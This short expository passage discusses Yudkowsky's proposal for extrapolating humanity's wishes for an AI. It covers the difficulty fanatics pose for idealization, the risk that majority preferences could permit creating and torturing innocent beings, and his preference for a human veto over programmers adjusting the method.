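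Any method of idealization that respects people's own wishes about how to reflect has difficulty with fanatics. A fanatic may not want to learn more or consider the other side. If the method leaves him alone, his desire to punish stays as it is, but if it makes him reflect anyway, he can object that the result is no longer what he wants. Yudkowsky saw a related danger in combining everyone's wishes. He thought that most people probably want to become kinder, but admitted he was guessing. If only 20 per cent of humanity would turn out kind, the majority might adopt rules that allow people to create innocent beings and torture them. He regarded this as a real possibility but was reluctant to forbid it in advance, because programmers who adjusted the method until they liked the outcome would be imposing their own values. He was more willing to let someone inspect the predicted outcome and veto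 it before it took effect.
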